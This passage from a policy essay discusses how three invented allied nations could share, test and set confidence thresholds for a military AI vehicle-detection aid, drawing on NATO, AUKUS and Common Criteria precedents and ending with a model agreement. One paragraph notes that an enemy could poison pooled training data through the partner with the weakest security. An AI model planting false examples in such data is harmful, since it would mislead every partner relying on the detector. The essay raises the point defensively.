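A formula for splitting the difference would also reward exaggeration. If the partners added up their declared weights, the totals for misses and false alarms would each be 11, and the shared threshold would be 0.5. If A then claimed that a miss was 99 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about 0.1, the level A wanted. C could exaggerate just as easily, and the declared weights would soon no longer show the partners' real standards.

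### Possible bargains

Applying the strictest partner's rule to everyone would let any partner use any output. This suits rules on record-keeping, but with thresholds it isn't clear who is strictest, because C is strictest about false alarms and A about misses. If the partners chose C's threshold, A would probably keep a private copy of the aid set at 0.1, and the coalition would lose its common picture of the battlefield. This approach would also give a veto to whichever partner worries most, even one with few soldiers at risk.

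The partners could also agree on a common minimum and let each nation add stricter requirements for itself. This works well where a nation can ask for more without taking anything from the others. If all three agree that one analyst must check each flag before a strike, C can require two for its own strikes and A loses nothing. It works less well for the threshold, because raising it avoids false alarms only by missing more vehicles. A minimum of 0.1 would not address C's fears, and a minimum of 0.5 would already be too high for A.

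Setting a separate threshold for each use may remove much of the disagreement, because partners often have different uses in mind. Partner A may be thinking about which pictures to open and partner C about which buildings to bomb. Even C could probably accept 0.1 for opening pictures. B would need that setting too, because it won't stop searching every tile unless the aid flags at least 90 percent of vehicles, and at 0.5 the aid flags only 60 percent. For strikes, A might accept a threshold much closer to C's 0.9.

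Tiers fail when an output made for one use is later put to another. Say an officer from A puts a doubtful flag on a shared map so that a drone will take a closer look. The drone is busy, and its red symbol stays on the map. Three days later, a planner looking for targets finds the symbol and cannot tell that it was only a suggestion about where to fly.

Governments could also attach national caveats, which restrict how their forces may be used in a coalition. Several NATO members used caveats to keep their troops out of the most dangerous parts of Afghanistan. C could similarly restrict the use of its information by labelling its outputs "not for strikes". This would let C contribute without abandoning its standards, as long as the label stays attached to the outputs.

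The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* raises the question of how American coalitions will cope when different nations' AI systems pass outputs to operators and analysts across the force. Suppose nation A's aid gives a tile a score of 0.15, and A sends the flag to B with the score attached. B's software has no field for the score, so it forwards only a position and the word "vehicle" to C's artillery. C's gunners would want 90 percent confidence, but their target is probably a tractor, even though nobody in the chain has broken a rule. The article calls for a shared glossary and for tests that resemble coalition use. Those tests should follow an output to the last nation that could act on it.

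The last option is to share the measurements and keep separate thresholds. All three nations would accept the same test results and receive the same scores, and each would apply its own threshold to its own map. Their penalties would be 288, 60 and 79 points, the lowest available to each. A would have to send scores for every tile above 0.1 instead of a yes or no, which is a small extra burden.

Partners cannot use separate thresholds when one output triggers a joint action. A and B would act on a tile scored at 0.6 and C would not, but if A's drone guides C's artillery, A and C must make a single decision about whether to fire. Even when A strikes alone, any of C's soldiers nearby bear the risk of A's false alarms, as the British Tornado crew bore the risk of Patriot's.

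For joint strikes, the fairest rule is probably to require a probability above the threshold of every nation that takes part or has people in danger. This is the strictest partner's rule again, but it applies only where partners share the consequences. It may also restrict A less than it seems to, because C's standard applies to the final probability and not to the aid's first score. If a second source has the same error rates as the aid and makes its mistakes independently, its confirmation multiplies the odds by 45, so any tile that the aid scored above about 0.17 would pass C's threshold of 0.9. A second model run on the same blurred picture wouldn't count as independent confirmation, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

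### AI and older strains between allies

Lin-Greenberg (2020), in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI will aggravate problems alliances have always had in sharing work and making decisions together. In the Kosovo air war of 1999, many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons or lacked the training to use them, so a handful of allies did most of the bombing. He expects a similar gap in AI capability to cause resentment between "haves" and "have-nots".

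Even with identical software, nations with different values could feel the same resentment. C would mark 30 of the day's 100 vehicles and A would mark 90. If each nation's forces dealt only with the vehicles marked on their own map, A might feel that it was fighting C's war as well.

Public opinion can widen these gaps. In a survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 74 percent of South Koreans and 72 percent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 percent of Americans. He suggests that an allied government might therefore restrict such weapons on its own territory, where American troops may be based.

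He also thinks that AI makes the old reluctance to share intelligence more damaging. Allies usually exchange finished reports, which omit technical details about the source, but training a model can require large amounts of raw data with those details left in. Once partners pool their data, an enemy can plant false examples through the member with the weakest network security. The invented nations therefore have a reason to record who supplied each test tile, since corrupted tiles from one partner could mislead all three about the aid.

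The argument about time has a Cold War precedent. Until 1978, NATO analysts thought the Soviet Union and its allies would need 30 days to prepare an attack, leaving Western leaders about a week to decide on a response. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and the decision time to four. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for political approval. It later considered letting lower-level commanders fire at incoming missiles under rules agreed in advance. Lin-Greenberg recommends similar delegation for AI-enabled warfare, but warns that junior commanders might use force in ways their governments don't want.

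Agreed thresholds are a modest form of such delegation. If C's government has already said it wants 90 percent confidence before a joint strike, its officer doesn't have to call home for approval when a fleeting target appears. The officer still needs time to judge whether the attack is lawful and wise.

Lin-Greenberg is less convincing on unequal trust. He cites a 2018 survey in which 13 percent of people in Japan trusted AI, compared with 25 percent in the United States and 43 percent in Turkey, and infers that policymakers and commanders from some countries may be more reluctant to use it. But the survey asked the public about AI in general. In the West Point experiment, cadets and civilians with similar stated trust behaved quite differently, so these percentages may be a poor guide to how a Japanese officer would treat a particular detector. They also combine factual and moral judgments,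 because a person may distrust AI for being inaccurate or for being used to kill. His article draws on alliance theory and historical analogies, and he presents it as a first step towards research that could test its claims.

He proposes that allies begin with narrow formal agreements, as the United States and Singapore did in 2019 when they focused their AI cooperation on disaster relief. He suggests that governments could use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several parties calculate a shared result without revealing their inputs. He also points to the Afghan Mission Network, which connected the separate computer systems of a force from more than three dozen countries. The network is an encouraging precedent for moving data, but its users didn't have to agree on what confidence level a machine's output needed before someone acted on it.

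### Accepting another nation's certificate

If every partner tested every version of every system, they would duplicate a great deal of work. Mutual recognition, in which one nation accepts another's test results or certificates, has long helped allies avoid this with ordinary equipment.

Under NATO's quality assurance agreement, STANAG 4107, one member's government inspectors can check a supplier on behalf of another member that is buying the goods. If Norway bought radios from an Italian factory, for example, Italian inspectors could do the checks. The United States ratified the agreement with reservations, but its procurement rule *246.406 Foreign governments* requires US defence agencies to follow it when they ask another member for such help. The catalogue GlobalSpec lists versions from 1997 onwards, and the 2006 edition's stated aim concerns "defence products".

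This assumes that a buyer can specify a good product in a contract and that the thousandth radio will be much like the first. But the developer of the invented aid might replace the inspected version a month later. Like NATO's planned process certificate, an inspection by A's officials could give B more reason to believe A's figures, but it couldn't show how well the aid finds vehicles in B's forest.

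The Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computer products, are closer to the coalition's problem because they cover software. Participants in their recognition arrangement should accept one another's certificates, but can decline one in a particular application if national law or an official obligation gives them grounds. B would want a similar clause so that it could refuse one of A's certificates without leaving the agreement.

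Recognition under the arrangement also has limits. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, explains in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* that the version ratified in 2014 covers evaluations against jointly written requirements, and other evaluations only up to the second of seven assurance levels. Governments accept each other's lighter checks but have not promised to accept the most demanding ones. A coalition might well reach a similar agreement, with B accepting A's routine tests but insisting on its own before anyone relies on the aid for strikes.

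A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product in the configuration the evaluators tested. The Common Criteria arrangement also recognises evaluations of how a developer fixes flaws found later. These evaluations are useful, but a sound procedure doesn't guarantee that each fix works.

Perhaps the best idea to borrow is shadow certification, in which experts from other participating countries watch a national certification body at work. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement's *Operating Procedures* (2004), these experts need at least two years' experience as certifiers. They study the body's documents and then spend two weeks on site. B and C could send testers to A's test office for a similar visit. If satisfied with its methods, they could accept its results for small updates and save their own sealed tests for larger ones.

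Military airworthiness adds a way to handle change. An airworthiness authority certifies that a type of aircraft is safe to fly in a stated configuration, and an ally that has examined the authority's methods can accept the certificate. Engineers then sort later modifications into minor ones, which need little review, and major ones, which need fresh approval. To do this, they must be able to judge beforehand which modifications matter, as they usually can with a new seat bracket. Retraining a detector on 500 pictures of snow, however, might look minor but make its results in the desert worse. The partners would therefore have to run the new version on their fixed tiles before classifying the change by its measured effect.

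Stanley-Lockman (2021), in *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, notes that existing certificates for systems that keep learning may not account for behaviour they acquire later. She also describes legal agreements on test and evaluation that allies could use now. The United States had bilateral agreements of this kind with 11 countries, including Australia, Britain, France and Germany. They let each side pay to use the other's test facilities, and let the Pentagon assign its staff to work there. She writes that joint facilities might be technically better, but governments would first have to agree on budgets and control.

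A coalition could hold its sealed tests under agreements like these. Stanley-Lockman adds that when a system performs predictably at an unfamiliar foreign site, allies have evidence that it can do more than pass American tests. The invented partners would do best to recognise each other's methods and testers for several years at a time, but to treat each result as valid only for the system version and conditions tested.

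### What allies have agreed so far

The AUKUS countries (Australia, Britain and the United States) have gone further than most in exchanging models. In a surveillance trial at Upavon in England in April 2023, they used AI models on one another's drones and retrained models in flight, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2023). It was the first time they had put jointly developed AI on coalition drones for such a mission.

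A later trial took place during Project Convergence, a US-run exercise. Several drones from each nation flew in the same airspace while a joint team retrained the AI and loaded it onto them. A human operator could locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* reports a "seamless exchange of data and control" between the three nations' technologies.

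Neither account includes a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a comparison of the models before and after retraining. The trials showed that allies can move a model from one nation's aircraft to another's, which is an achievement, but didn't reveal to the public how each nation decided a model was good enough to accept.

Retraining in flight is particularly hard to reconcile with mutual recognition, since a version may exist for only an hour. Partners could approve the retraining procedure instead of each version. For instance, the drone could carry a fixed set of test tiles and adopt a new version only if that version found at least as many of the vehicles in them as the old one. As in B's drift checks, testing on about 70 tiles with vehicles would usually catch a 10-point fall in sensitivity, but it wouldn't show whether the new version had learned anything useful about the enemy's latest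 camouflage.

AUKUS will soon have to answer these questions at sea. The Ministry of Defence's *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats* announces that Britain will lead work on three payloads for underwater drones, including equipment to detect and classify threats. All three navies are due to have access to the payloads from 2027.

Britain's two agreements of 2026 are broader and vaguer. The *Joint Declaration of Intent* (UK government, 2026), which President Zelensky and Prime Minister Burnham signed on 24 August, gives Britain access to Ukraine's battlefield data. It lists "joint assurance" among the subjects on which the two governments will work together, but it doesn't define the term or set any test, and it creates no legal obligations. The governments promised further arrangements within a few months and chose to begin with pilot projects. One of these, described in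 the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*, uses buried fibre-optic cable as a sensor to protect a British defence site. This is a sensible place to start, because a false alarm at a perimeter fence usually means only that a guard has to walk a short distance to check it.

On 22 September, Burnham announced the start of work on an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States. The UK government's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026) names the British taskforce and the Pentagon AI office that will cooperate, and promises "trusted, interoperable capabilities" without explaining who must trust them or on what evidence. The two governments don't appear to have published the text of an agreement.

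More limited deals have been easier to specify. *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards* (Scher, 2026) reports that the United States and Britain signed a declaration of intent in March 2026 to create common data standards for counter-drone systems. Common formats would help one country's software read another's warnings, but they don't settle how reliable a warning has to be. Britain and Germany also plan to test, develop and eventually field military AI together. Officials will meet in spring 2027 to work out the details and have not yet announced any systems or budgets, according to *Marea Britanie și Germania intenționează să dezvolte împreună sisteme*, on the Romanian news site caleaeuropeana.ro.

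None of these public documents sets a performance threshold, a required amount of evidence or a drift limit, or gives partners a right to withdraw. Governments may have put such terms in classified annexes, or avoided them because vague promises are easier to sign. A War on the Rocks article on British military AI calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how forces use these systems, and notes that international efforts have not yet produced common standards.

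Joint assurance will also depend on companies that aren't party to the agreement between governments. *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, mentions claims that Anthropic withheld its latest model from Britain's AI Security Institute. If suppliers can refuse access to a government's own testers, two governments can guarantee each other a test of a commercial model only if their contracts with the supplier give them that right.

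### A model agreement for the invented nations

A, B and C could fit their bargain on one page. The periods and percentages are illustrations that real partners would have to negotiate.

1. Scope. This agreement covers the vehicle-detection aid, by day, over desert, farmland and forest. The partners treat all other tasks and conditions as untested.
2. Visibility. For every tile scored above 0.1, A supplies the score, picture, sensor, capture time and version. A also supplies a weekly random sample of the other tiles, operating logs, a list of known weaknesses and a list of waived tests. B and C may each run sealed tests at a neutral site.
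3. Metrics. The partners count vehicles found, vehicles missed and false alarms separately for each terrain. They also publish to one another how often tiles in each score band held a vehicle. Nobody quotes overall accuracy.
4. Evidence. A partner may stop searching unflagged tiles in full only where its own sealed test supports at least 90 percent sensitivity with 95 percent confidence, and shadow running and an adversarial test reveal no serious weakness. Results from one partner's analysts don't count for another's.
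5. Thresholds. Analysts open every tile scored above 0.1. For its own map, A uses 0.1, B uses 0.5 and C uses 0.9. A joint strike, or any strike that endangers a partner's people, needs an independent second source and a final probability above the threshold of every nation involved. Each commander remains responsible for obeying the law.
6. Caveats. Every output carries its score, version and national caveats. The partners' software must refuse an output that arrives without them.
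7. Drift. Each partner keeps a running score of finds and misses for each terrain, adds checks when it reaches 15, and restricts use there when it reaches 30. Any partner may restrict its own use sooner.
8. Notification. A gives 14 days' notice of a planned change and immediate notice of an urgent one. B and C keep each new version in shadow mode until it passes their tests. A may retrain the aid in flight only by a procedure that all three have approved. Every partner reports a suspected strike on civilians or allies within 24 hours.
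9. Withdrawal. Any partner may stop using the aid at once, without penalty. If A withdraws the aid, B and C may run the last version they accepted for another 90 days.
10. Disputes. The partners settle disagreements about performance with a new sealed test, run by people whom all three accept. A disagreement about the cost of errors leaves each nation's threshold as it is.

A would probably object most to the 14 days' notice and the 90 days of continued use, since both limit its control over its own software. B could accept shorter notice, because it can keep a new version in shadow mode for as long as it likes. It should be more reluctant to give up the 90 days, which would give it time to bring in analysts and train them to search by eye. If A broke the agreement, B's main remedy would be to stop using the aid, and its threat to do so is credible only if it can still find vehicles without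 the aid.
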